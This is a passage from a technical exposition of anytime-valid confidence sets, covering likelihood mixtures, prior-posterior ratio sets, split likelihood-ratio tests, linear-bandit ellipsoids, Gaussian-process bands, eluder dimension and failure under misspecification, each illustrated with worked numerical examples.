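Another repair uses all the rivals together. The learner assigns them weights before seeing any data, in the form of a prior distribution π over the class, and compares each hypothesis with the weighted average of the likelihoods:

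keep θ if p(data | θ) ≥ δ × Σ_ν π(ν) p(data | ν).

For a continuous class, an integral replaces the sum. Each fixed rival's likelihood ratio to the truth is a martingale that starts at 1, so their average with fixed weights is also a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, this average stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) traces its use for confidence sequences back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

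With equal weights of 1/9, the threshold based on the average likelihood gives the coin a log-likelihood radius of 4.92 below the best fit, compared with 5.19 under the union bound. This radius is never larger than the union bound's, because the average of nine likelihoods is at least a ninth of the largest. It is smaller when several hypotheses fit well, because each of them raises the average.

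The weights affect the size of the set but not its coverage. If a confident learner had placed half the weight on 0.6 and spread the rest evenly, the radius would have been 3.65. A badly mistaken learner who had placed 90% on 0.2 would have had a radius of 7.11. In this example, both would have reported {0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. The penalty for a low weight is mild because it is logarithmic, so giving a hypothesis a hundredth of the weight adds at most ln 100 = 4.6 to the radius. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, found the same pattern when they varied the prior for the contents of an urn. An accurate prior gave the narrowest sets, but even a very inaccurate prior gave usable sets. They recommend a uniform prior for anyone with no idea of the answer.

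For a single coefficient with an approximately normal estimate, Di Caterina and colleagues give the mixture interval in closed form:

estimate ± s √( ln((τ² + s²)/s²) + (estimate − m)²/(τ² + s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Here s is the standard error, and the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. If τ = 1, s = 0.1 and the estimate equals m, the 95% interval extends 3.26 standard errors on either side, where the ordinary interval extends 1.96. With a hundred times as much data, s is 0.01 and the multiplier is 3.90. Keeping the interval valid whenever one looks at the data therefore takes only a modestly larger multiplier as the data accumulate, and the half-width still falls from 0.326 to 0.039.

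Di Caterina and colleagues also tried to tighten the interval by setting m and τ from a preliminary batch of 200 observations. In some simulations with small batches, the chance of ever missing the truth then rose slightly above the permitted 10%. The normal approximation adds further error, so the formula lacks the exact guarantee of the full mixture.

### The prior-posterior ratio

Bayes' rule turns the mixture set into something that a Bayesian can read off directly. The posterior probability of θ is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the average likelihood:

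π(θ | data) = π(θ) × p(data | θ) / Σ_ν π(ν) p(data | ν).

Dividing by π(θ) shows that the posterior-to-prior ratio equals the ratio that the mixture set uses. Therefore

keep θ if π(θ | data) ≥ δ × π(θ).

At δ = 0.05, the learner drops a hypothesis only when its posterior probability is less than a twentieth of its prior probability. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas introduced this *prior-posterior ratio* set. In the coin example with a uniform prior, each bias starts at 11.1% and stays in the set if its posterior probability is at least 0.56%.

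| Bias θ | Prior | Posterior | In the 95% credible set? | In the 95% confidence set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 0.005% | no | no |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 4.5% | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 76.2% | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 11.1% | 19.3% | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | 11.1% | 0.015% | no | no |

The smallest 95% credible set is {0.6, 0.7}, which has a posterior probability of 95.5%. The confidence set also contains 0.5, because the fair coin has become less probable by a factor of only about 2.5, and exclusion requires a factor of 20.

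The difference is larger when the prior is lopsided. In the earlier example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time had a prior probability of 1%, and the credible set after one toss always excluded it. The ratio rule keeps the biased hypothesis as long as its posterior is at least 0.05%. The posterior is 1.8% after heads and 0.2% after tails, so both hypotheses stay in the set. A low prior no longer counts against a hypothesis, because the rule depends only on how much the data changed its probability.

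However, a prior-posterior ratio set is always also a credible set of at least level 1 − δ under the same prior. Each excluded hypothesis has a posterior probability below δ times its prior probability, and the priors sum to 1, so the excluded hypotheses together have a posterior probability below δ. In the coin example, the set's posterior probability is 99.98%. Anyone who accepts the prior can make the Bayesian statement about this set, and the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on accepting the prior. The set is larger than it would need to be for either purpose alone.

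Kirschner and colleagues point out that the rule never excludes a hypothesis with a prior of zero, because its posterior is also zero and the inequality still holds. To avoid this, they suggest limiting the class to hypotheses with a nonzero prior, provided that the true one is still among them.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply the method to an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, from which an observer draws without replacement. In their example, the 95% sets for the numbers of green and red balls stopped overlapping after 61 draws, so the observer could stop and announce that most balls were green. The draws are not independent, since each one changes what remains in the urn, but the proof needs only the probability of each draw given the earlier ones.

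### Fitting on one half and testing on the other

A learner who will look at the data only once can use a simpler method. Wasserman and colleagues split the data at random into two halves, D₀ and D₁. They fit a hypothesis θ̂₁ to D₁ by any method and use D₀ to compare it with every member of the class:

keep θ if ℓ₀(θ) ≥ ℓ₀(θ̂₁) − ln(1/δ),

where ℓ₀ is the log-likelihood on D₀ alone. Once D₁ is known, θ̂₁ is a fixed rival, so its likelihood ratio to the truth on D₀ has an expected value of at most 1. Markov's inequality then bounds the chance that the ratio exceeds 1/δ by δ. The threshold is ln 20 = 3.00 for any class, with any number of parameters.

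The classical alternative uses Wilks's theorem. In well-behaved models with d parameters, twice the log-likelihood gap between the maximum-likelihood fit and the truth approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom as the sample grows. For one parameter, the 95% point is 3.84, so the threshold for the gap is 1.92. Applying this threshold to all biases between 0 and 1 gives an interval from 0.523 to 0.711 for the coin.

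The split method's threshold of 3.00 gives a guarantee at every sample size, while Wilks's 1.92 gives an approximation for large ones. The two numbers are not directly comparable because they apply to different gaps. The split method measures fit on half the data, D₀, where gaps between hypotheses are about half as large, so its 3.00 is comparable to about 6 on the full data. It also measures gaps from θ̂₁, which has not seen D₀ and usually fits it worse than the truth does, whereas the maximum-likelihood fit to the full data always fits that data at least as well as the truth. Wilks's threshold must therefore rise with the number of parameters, to 9.15 for ten, while the split threshold stays at 3.00. With many parameters, θ̂₁ predicts D₀ worse, and more hypotheses come within 3.00 of it.

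The net effect is easiest to calculate for the mean of n normal observations in d dimensions with unit variance. *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021) shows that the split set is then a ball centred on the mean of D₀, with squared radius (4/n) ln(1/δ) plus the squared distance between the means of the two halves. That distance term averages 4d/n. At δ = 0.05, the average squared radius is 4.2 times the classical one for d = 1, 2.8 times for d = 10 and 3.3 times for d = 100. Wasserman and colleagues show that the ratio approaches 4 in high dimensions. The split set is therefore usually about twice as wide as the classical one, or somewhat less, and both shrink at the same rate as n grows.

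The set also depends on how the learner splits the data. Suppose the coin landed heads 33 times in one half of the tosses and 29 times in the other. If the learner fits on the first half, the best fit is 0.7, and testing on the second half gives {0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. If it swaps the halves, the best fit is 0.6 and the set is {0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8}. Wasserman and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which averages the two likelihood ratios and keeps every hypothesis whose average is at most 1/δ. The ratios are 5.3 and 657 for 0.4, and 104 and 9.9 for 0.8. Both averages exceed 20, so cross-fitting excludes both hypotheses and leaves {0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. If several quantities each have an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, even if they depend on each other. The learner may therefore average over as many random splits as computing time allows, but picking the split with the most favourable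 result would invalidate the guarantee.

Where Wilks's theorem holds, it gives smaller sets than splitting does, and Wasserman and colleagues do not propose to replace them. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, also find the classical test the most powerful in their comparison, although refined versions of the split test come closer to it than the basic version. Splitting is useful mainly for models where the theorem fails, such as a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of components, for which the likelihood ratio has no tractable limiting distribution. Wasserman and colleagues tested for a second component with 200 observations and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. The split test almost never raised a false alarm, and it had reasonable power once each component's mean was more than one standard deviation from their midpoint. A bootstrap test,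 which simulates data from the fitted one-component model, detected the second component more often. Its false-alarm rate was also acceptable in that simulation, but there is no proof that it will be elsewhere.

The classical conditions are doubtful for neural networks, among other models, because many settings of the weights represent the same function. The split proof doesn't require a unique best setting, but it does require probabilities from a model class that contains the truth, and a way to decide which of the many other networks pass the test.

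### One framework for all of them

Kirschner and colleagues showed in 2025 that these constructions belong to one family. Before each observation, the learner chooses a distribution μ over the class, which may depend on all earlier data, and predicts with the average of the hypotheses under μ. The set is

keep θ if ℓ_t(θ) ≥ Σ_s ln( Σ_ν μ_(s−1)(ν) p(y_s | ν) ) − ln(1/δ).

This is the set built by predicting each toss from the earlier ones if μ places all its weight on the current estimate, and the mixture set if the learner updates μ by Bayes' rule. For example, with two heads in a row, a uniform prior over the nine biases gives the first head probability 0.5, and the posterior then gives the second probability 0.633. The product is 0.317, which is also the average of θ² over the nine biases. Laplace's rule is likewise the prediction of a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1. The split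 method also fits the scheme if the learner starts keeping score only at the second half and never updates the fit after that.

Updating by Bayes' rule gives the same set as averaging with the original prior, so it brings no gain. A learner who wants a smaller set has to predict better than the Bayesian average or choose a better prior.

For large models, the average likelihood is usually impossible to compute exactly. Kirschner and colleagues therefore also give a variational version, which replaces it with a lower bound. For any distribution ρ over the class, the logarithm of the average likelihood is at least

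ELBO(ρ) = Σ_ν ρ(ν) ℓ(ν) − KL(ρ ‖ π),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ is from the prior π. The name stands for "evidence lower bound". The set contains every θ with ℓ(θ) ≥ ELBO(ρ) − ln(1/δ). A lower threshold can only enlarge the set, so a poor approximation costs precision and not coverage.

The coin example illustrates the trade-off. If ρ places all its weight on 0.6, the radius is 3.00 + ln 9 = 5.19, the same as with the union bound. If ρ places 80% on 0.6 and 20% on 0.7, the radius is 4.97. The exact posterior gives the smallest radius, 4.92. For a continuous class, however, ρ cannot place all its weight on one point, because its divergence from the prior would be infinite and the set would be the whole class.

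Kueffner and colleagues compared many such methods on decision processes with unknown transition probabilities, counting the samples each needed to bound the chance of reaching a goal to a given precision. On average, three likelihood-ratio methods needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many samples as the best method for each problem. An earlier method with a sound guarantee needed 50 times as many. Some of this improvement comes from choosing more efficiently what to sample, rather than from likelihood ratios. With the same improved procedure, a classical interval with a union bound over sample sizes needed only 1.6 times as many samples as the best method.

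### Worst-case radii

The regret-based version of Kirschner and colleagues avoids computing the average likelihood at all. *Regret* is the extra log loss that a sequence of predictions incurs compared with the best single hypothesis in hindsight. On the coin, the equal-weight mixture has a log loss of 68.42 and the bias 0.6 has 66.49, so the regret is 1.93. If theory guarantees that some prediction algorithm never has a regret above B_t, then

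keep θ if ℓ_t(θ) ≥ ℓ_t(θ̂) − ln(1/δ) − B_t

is a valid confidence sequence. The learner has to compute only the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit and does not need to run the algorithm, since its existence is enough for the proof. For a finite class, Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior has a regret of at most ln|Θ|, which returns the radius of 5.19 from the union bound.

The choice of predictor also determines how fast the set shrinks. In *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, intervals for the mean of bounded data have width of order √((ln(1/δ) + regret)/n) after n observations. An ordinary mixture typically has regret of order ln n. A prior that Robbins designed reduces this to order ln ln n, the best possible rate, but its regret can grow in proportion to n on unusual data.

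A bound that holds for every possible data sequence can be very large. In logistic regression, the probability of a "yes" depends on a weighted sum of d features, and the class consists of all weight vectors of length at most S. Kirschner and colleagues use a known regret bound for this class,

B_t = 10 d ln(e + St/(2d)).

For d = 5, S = 1 and t = 1,000, this is 50 × ln 102.7, or about 232. Adding ln(1/δ) brings the radius to about 235, so the choice of δ now has little effect on it.

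Such a set excludes almost nothing. Suppose the feature vectors also have length at most 1. Then every hypothesis in the class predicts "yes" with a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if the true effect were as strong as the class allows, after 1,000 observations the true hypothesis's expected log-likelihood would be only 111 higher than that of the hypothesis that all weights are zero. A radius of 235 would therefore almost certainly leave the zero-weight hypothesis in the set, so the learner could not conclude that any feature matters.

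Most of the 232 comes from looseness in the bound. If the feature vectors have length 1 and point evenly in all five directions, and the best fit is well inside the class, then averaging over a uniform prior adds only between 6 and 7 to the radius, according to a standard approximation called Laplace's method. The total radius is then about 10. Anyone who can compute or approximate the average likelihood should therefore use it instead of the closed formula. Many practitioners instead shrink the formula's radius by hand, which gives up the proof of coverage.

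## Building the set from squared errors

Many models predict a number without attaching probabilities to it, so they have no likelihood. The usual measure of their fit is the sum of squared errors. The coverage proof then needs only a limit on the size of the noise, not a full probability model for the data.

### The ellipsoid for linear models

Suppose a learner predicts the sweetness of papayas from five measurements, such as softness and weight. Tasters score each fruit relative to an average papaya, which scores 0. A papaya with measurements x has expected score θ*·x, where θ* is a vector of five unknown weights, and the taster reports this score plus noise. The learner scales the measurements so that every x has length at most 1.

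Regularized least squares picks the weight vector θ̂ that minimizes

Σ_s (y_s − θ·x_s)² + λ‖θ‖².

The penalty λ > 0 pulls the weights towards zero and makes the solution unique even when there are fewer papayas than measurements. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, build the confidence set around this fit. After T observations, the rule is

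keep θ if √( Σ_s (θ·x_s − θ̂·x_s)² + λ‖θ − θ̂‖² ) ≤ β_T,

with the radius

β_T = R √( 2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + T/(dλ)) ) + √λ·S.

The left-hand side of the rule measures how far the predictions of θ and θ̂ differ on the past inputs, plus a small term for the weights themselves. The vectors that satisfy it form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* at every sample size at once, even if the learner chose each input after seeing the earlier results. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier papers overlooked that such inputs depend on past noise.

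R is the sub-Gaussian noise level, in the same units as the score. Given everything that happened before, the noise η must satisfy E[e^(uη)] ≤ e^(u²R²/2) for every real number u. Normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation R meets this condition, and so does any mean-zero noise confined to an interval of length 2R. R = ½ therefore meets the condition for outcomes that are always 0 or 1.

S is an upper limit on the length of θ*. Because no input is longer than 1, S also limits how far any papaya's expected score can be from zero. The term √λ·S accounts for the bias that the penalty introduces. The learner has to know R and S in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if either is set below its true value.

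The dimension d is the number of weights, here five. Each weight gives the model another way to fit noise, so the radius grows roughly with √d. The radius depends on the sample size T only through a logarithm.

| Setting | Radius |
|---|---|
| R = S = λ = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.05, T = 1,000 | 6.70 |
| the same with T = 10,000 | 7.63 |
| the same with δ = 0.005 | 7.09 |
| the same with S = 2 | 7.70 |
| the same with R = 2 | 12.4 |
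| the same with d = 50 | 13.6 |

Reducing the failure probability tenfold increases the radius by 6%, while doubling the noise level increases it by 85%. The choice of λ has little effect within a reasonable range. A smaller λ reduces the bias term but increases the logarithm. The radius is 6.95 at λ = 0.1 and 7.77 at λ = 10.

### Where the radius comes from

The proof is an application of the method of mixtures from the previous section. Let V = λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ, a d-by-d matrix that records how often and how strongly the inputs have pointed in each direction, and let Z = Σ_s η_s x_s, which collects the noise. The error of the fit then splits into two parts:

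θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹Z − λV⁻¹θ*.

In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, the first part has length √(ZᵀV⁻¹Z). The second part has length at most √λ·S, which gives the last term of the radius.

To bound it, take a fixed rival θ* + Rν and compute the score

exp( ν·Z/R − ½ Σ_s (ν·x_s)² ).

If the noise is normal with standard deviation R, this score is exactly the likelihood ratio of the rival to the truth, which is a martingale. For any other noise of level R, the expected next value is at most the present one, and Ville's inequality still applies. Now average the score over rivals drawn from a normal distribution centred on the truth. The learner does not know that centre, but only the proof uses it. The average has a closed form, and Ville's inequality turns it into

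√(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) ≤ R √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V / det(λI)) )

at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The ratio of determinants grows with the variety of the inputs. It is largest when they point evenly in all d directions, where it equals (1 + T/(dλ))^d. The formula for β_T uses this maximum, but a learner can use the actual determinant instead. If all 1,000 papayas had identical measurements of length 1, the ratio would be 1,001 and the radius would be 4.59 instead of 6.70. Updating the determinant takes little computation, because each new input x multiplies it by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x.

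In the running example, the two earlier formulas that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare with their own give radii of about 273 (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) and 249 (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2010). The textbook ellipsoid for normal noise has a radius of 3.33, but it holds only for one sample size and for inputs fixed in advance. The set from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is roughly twice as wide as the textbook ellipsoid, but it allows the analyst to look at any time and to choose inputs along the way.

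A further reduction comes from centring the normal distribution at zero, as an ordinary prior would be. The bias term then moves under the square root, and the radius becomes

√( R² (2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V / det(λI))) + λS² ),

which is at most 5.79 in the example. Kirschner and colleagues likewise report tighter sets for linear regression from likelihood mixing. The 2011 inequality nevertheless remains in wide use. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still derives its ellipsoid from it, and *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) studies the same kind of martingale alongside regret.

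### Why the set shrinks while its radius grows

The radius limits the total disagreement with θ̂ over all past inputs, and each observation adds a term to this total. If a weight vector differs from θ̂ by a fixed amount, its total squared disagreement grows in proportion to T while the squared radius grows only like ln T, so the vector eventually leaves the set.

For a new papaya x, every retained weight vector gives a prediction within β_T √(xᵀV⁻¹x) of θ̂·x. If the past inputs have length 1 and are spread evenly across all five dimensions, the square root equals 1/√(1 + T/5) for any x of length 1.

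| Observations T | Radius | Largest distance from the fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.70 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 7.63 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 8.45 | 0.06 |

After 100 papayas, the ellipsoid adds little because S = 1 already keeps every expected score between −1 and 1. Any retained vector longer than S is worth discarding because it cannot be the true vector.

The ellipsoid shrinks only in directions that the data cover. Suppose one of the five measurements was zero for every papaya so far, and the inputs are spread evenly over the other four directions. For a fruit that differs only in the missing measurement, √(xᵀV⁻¹x) stays at 1, so the allowed distance is the whole radius, which rises from 6.30 at T = 1,000 to 7.11 at T = 10,000. Only the limit S constrains the prediction for such a fruit.

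### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A weighted sum of measurements cannot describe a papaya that is sweetest at medium softness. Kernel methods allow curved relationships. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice for a single measurement is e^(−(x−x′)²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gaussian-process regression uses the kernel as the covariance of a prior distribution over functions. For every input x, it returns a posterior mean μ_T(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ_T(x):

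μ_T(x) = k_T(x)ᵀ (K_T + λI)⁻¹ y,

σ_T²(x) = k(x, x) − k_T(x)ᵀ (K_T + λI)⁻¹ k_T(x).

K_T is the matrix of kernel values between past inputs, k_T(x) lists the kernel values between x and each past input, y is the list of observations, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression.

A Bayesian would report μ_T(x) ± 1.96 σ_T(x) as a 95% credible interval at one input. Credible intervals do not guarantee coverage, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, add that the band has to contain the unknown function f at every input and every sample size at once. The band that achieves this replaces 1.96 with a larger scale factor:

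|f(x) − μ_T(x)| ≤ β_T σ_T(x) for all x and T.

The most common formula for the factor, which Fiedler and colleagues take from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), is

β_T = B + R √( 2(γ_(T−1) + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

B is an upper limit on a norm of f, which plays the part of S. The *maximum information gain* γ_T is the largest value that ½ ln det(I + K_T/λ) can take over all choices of T inputs. It measures how much T observations could reveal about f if the learner picked the most informative ones. Fiedler and colleagues object that γ_T is difficult to work with and makes the band wider than necessary. They recommend a version that a computer can evaluate directly from the inputs actually observed:

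β_T = B + (R/√λ) √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K_T/λ) ).

For the kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, this is the linear ellipsoid again, with its radius divided by √λ. In this case, with five measurements, T = 1,000 and λ barely above 1, the information-gain factor is 6.87 for any inputs, while the determinant factor is 6.70 for evenly spread inputs and 4.59 for identical ones.

Flexible kernels can make the factor β much larger. Take the kernel e^(−(x−x′)²/2) with R = B = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. A learner who measures the same input 1,000 times gets β = 4.59 and a band of ±0.15 at that input. If the 1,000 inputs are all far apart, each observation gives almost no information about the others, and the log determinant reaches 1,000 ln 2, or 693. Then β is 27.4 and the band at each measured input is ±19, although B = 1 already confines the function to between −1 and 1.

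The norm bound B is the hardest quantity to supply. The norm is that of the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, the set of functions that weighted sums of kernel bumps can equal or approach. For a finite sum f = Σ_n a_n k(·, x_n), the squared norm is Σ_n Σ_m a_n a_m k(x_n, x_m). It grows with a function's height and with how sharply the function bends. With the kernel above, any function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the inputs are 3 apart, 4.1 if they are 0.5 apart, and 20 if they are 0.1 apart. Choosing B therefore means stating in advance how abruptly an unknown function can change. Fiedler and colleagues find such a limit very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

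### Noise that does not fit the assumption

The radii so far require noise that averages zero given the past. This assumption fails if, say, one taster scores several papayas in a row while in a bad mood. In *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025) allow the noise to depend on earlier noise, but assume that the expected noise, given everything up to m rounds earlier, is at most φ_m in absolute value, where φ_m shrinks as m grows. They split the observations into m interleaved series, so that neighbours within a series are m rounds apart, and combine the results for each series with a union bound.

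This increases the radius by a factor of roughly √m. With independent noise, their formula gives 6.96 for the running example at T = 1,000, close to the original 6.70. If the dependence fades as φ_m = e^(−m/2), the best choice is m = 8 and the radius is 19.6. Correlation that fades within a few rounds can therefore nearly triple the width of the set.

Another line of work replaces the worst-case noise level with the actual variance. A learner who knows only that outcomes are 0 or 1 has to use R = ½, which allows for a variance of 0.25. An event that happens 1% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, so an ellipsoid scaled to the true variance could in principle be five times narrower. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, prove such a bound and apply it to logistic regression. The bound uses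 the information gain instead of the dimension, so it also works for kernels with infinitely many features. But its constants are large, and one term in the radius is 78 times the information gain divided by √λ. Akhavan and colleagues say that a more cumbersome statement would reduce the constants considerably, and they credit two concurrent papers, by Chugg and Ramdas and by Metelli and colleagues, with a sharper dependence on the variance. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) deals with noise whose tails are too heavy for any R.

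### General function classes

For neural networks and most other nonlinear models, the retained parameters do not form an ellipsoid, but squared differences between predictions still make sense. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, use them to build a set for almost any class H of functions. They assume that H contains the true function f*, that all values lie between 0 and C, and that the noise has level R (they write σ). With f̂ for the least-squares fit, the rule is

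keep f if Σ_s (f(x_s) − f̂(x_s))² ≤ β².

For a finite class, the squared radius is

β² = 8R² ln(|H|/δ).

With 1,000 functions, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 79, regardless of the sample size. After 1,000 observations, a retained function may differ from f̂ by a root mean square of about 0.28 over the past inputs, and after 10,000 by about 0.09.

The proof compares one rival f with the truth. On an input where they differ by Δ, the rival's squared error exceeds that of the truth by Δ² − 2Δη. The first part counts against the rival every time, while the second averages zero. A martingale argument like the one for the ellipsoid then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all sample sizes,

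(squared error of f) − (squared error of f*) ≥ ½ ΣΔ² − 4R² ln(1/δ).

A rival can thus fit the data better than the truth f* only if ΣΔ² is at most 8R² ln(1/δ), so its past predictions must be close to the true ones. The union bound extends this to the whole class, with δ/|H| in place of δ. Since f̂ never fits worse than f*, the sum of squared differences between their predictions is at most 8R² ln(|H|/δ).

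The likelihood rule of the previous section also applies to this class. For normal noise with standard deviation R, it keeps every function whose sum of squared errors exceeds the smallest by at most 2R² ln(|H|/δ), which is 19.8 here. This limit is not directly comparable to 79, because 19.8 limits an excess error on noisy observations and 79 limits a distance between predictions.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extends the construction to functions that return a vector, such as a robot's next position and speed after an action. It replaces the squared difference between two numbers with the squared length of the difference between two predicted vectors, and keeps the same formula for the radius. This makes the set usable for models of how an environment changes.

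### Covering numbers

For an infinite class H, Russo and Van Roy apply the union bound to a finite approximation, much like the grid of biases for the coin. An *α-cover* is a finite collection of functions such that every member of H is within α of one of them at every input. The *covering number* N(α) is the size of the smallest such collection. The ten constants 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 cover all constant predictions between 0 and 1 to within α = 0.05, and 100 constants are enough for α = 0.005. Covering a class of functions with d adjustable numbers typically takes a grid in d dimensions, so ln N(α) grows like d ln(1/α).

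The squared radius becomes

β_T² = 8R² ln(N(α)/δ) + 2αT ( 8C + √(8R² ln(4T²/δ)) ).

The first term is the finite-class formula applied to the cover. The second accounts for the error from approximating a function by an element of the cover, and it is nearly zero if the learner sets α = 1/T². The approximation step can also fail, so the total failure probability is 2δ. A finite class does not need this step, so its failure probability remains δ.

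The more general construction can give a much larger radius than the ellipsoid. For linear functions of five measurements at T = 1,000 and a total failure probability of 5%, a standard bound on the covering number gives a squared radius of about 610. The radius is then 24.7, compared with 6.70 for the ellipsoid.

Large models need a much larger radius. Suppose a network has a million weights and a grid of ten values for each weight is fine enough. Then ln N is 2.3 million, and for yes-or-no outcomes (R = ½) the squared radius is at least 4.6 million. Two predictions between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so the set cannot exclude any network until there are more than 4.6 million observations. The number of weights surely overstates the effective size of such a class, but a proof needs some smaller number to use instead.

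### From past errors to new inputs

The rule limits disagreement on past inputs, but users care about new inputs. In a linear model, the matrix V converts the limit on past inputs into a limit on new ones. For a general class, this conversion depends on how far a function's values at some inputs determine its value at another.

Russo and Van Roy call an input x *ε-dependent* on earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if any two functions in the class with √(Σ_i (f(x_i) − f′(x_i))²) ≤ ε also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them, meaning that two functions in the class can nearly agree on the earlier inputs and still differ by more than ε at x. The *eluder dimension* at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one is ε′-independent of those before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε. The name refers to an imagined opponent who tries to show the learner poorly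 understood inputs for as long as possible.

Any two members of the confidence set are each within β of f̂, so their total squared disagreement on past inputs is at most 4β². Suppose that they differ by more than ε at a new input, and that this input is ε-dependent on each of K separate groups of past inputs. The two functions must then have a squared disagreement of more than ε² on every group, so K is less than 4β²/ε². But in a long run of such inputs, some input has to depend on many groups, because a group whose members are all independent of their predecessors cannot be longer than the eluder dimension. Counting the groups gives the result

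number of inputs with width above ε ≤ (4β²/ε² + 1) × (eluder dimension at ε).

The bound holds for any order of inputs, including one that an opponent chooses. It limits how often the width can be large but not when. It is also loose. For linear functions of five measurements with S = 1, Russo and Van Roy's formula bounds the eluder dimension by 169 at ε = 0.1. With 1,000 such functions in the class and β² = 79, the bound allows up to 5.4 million inputs to have a width above 0.1.

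| Function class | Growth of the eluder dimension, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| any class on n possible inputs | at most n |
| linear in d features | d |
| linear in d features, then a curve whose steepest slope is r times its gentlest | r²d |
| quadratic in d features | d² |
| one ReLU neuron with d inputs | exponential in d |

Russo and Van Roy derive the first three rows, and Osband and Van Roy add the quadratic class and versions for vector outputs. These classes are all reasonably easy to learn because an observation at one input usually constrains the function at many others.

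A class can have a small VC dimension and a large eluder dimension. Consider n functions, each equal to 1 at a different input and 0 at all the others. This class has VC dimension 1 and eluder dimension n. A learner who receives random inputs can predict 0 every time and be wrong only once in n predictions on average. But someone who has to find the one input with the value 1 may have to try nearly all of them, since each 0 rules out only one function.

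A single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks, can imitate this class. It computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input, w the weights and b the offset. In 24 dimensions, there is a known set of 196,560 unit vectors in which any two have an inner product of at most ½. If the neuron's weights are one of these vectors and b = −½, its output is ½ at that vector and 0 at all the others. A neuron with zero weights and the same offset gives the same outputs on the set except at that one vector. Each vector is therefore independent of all those before it, and the eluder dimension is at least 196,560 for any ε below ½. For linear functions of 24 inputs with S = 1, Russo and Van Roy's formula gives at most 497 at ε = 0.4. The size of the largest such set of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, so no bound of this type is useful for large networks.

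*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) treats the eluder dimension only as a warm-up and bases its theory on the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which also limits how well any algorithm can do. A huge eluder dimension does not invalidate the confidence set, because the coverage proof never uses the dimension. The widths may still become small, since the opponent's sequence of inputs may never occur in practice, but the builder has no guarantee of this before seeing any data. The width at a particular input then has to be found by searching for the two retained functions that disagree most there.

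## Building the set when no hypothesis in the class is true

The coverage proofs for likelihoods and squared errors assume that some hypothesis in the class is true. When none is, the procedure still returns a set, often a small one, but the stated coverage no longer holds. The builder can repair the likelihood method for some kinds of model error, or design the set from the start to cover the best hypothesis in the class under a chosen loss.

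### How a likelihood set fails

*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) gives an example with an almost fair coin and a class that contains only the biases 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.501. Neither hypothesis is true, but 3/4 has a slightly higher expected log-likelihood, so it is the best hypothesis in the class under log loss.

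Each head raises the log-likelihood of 3/4 relative to 1/4 by ln 3, or 1.10, and each tail lowers it by the same amount. With two hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the union-bound rule has a radius of ln 40 = 3.69, so it drops 3/4 as soon as tails lead by four. Heads have probability 0.501, so the lead is a random walk with almost no drift. The probability that tails ever lead by four is (0.499/0.501)⁴, or 98%, so the rule fails far more often than the 5% it was supposed to allow.

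The proof fails at the step that computes the average factor. Heads multiply the likelihood ratio of 1/4 to 3/4 by 1/3, and tails multiply it by 3, so the average factor is 0.501/3 + 0.499 × 3 = 1.66. Ville's inequality requires an average of at most 1.

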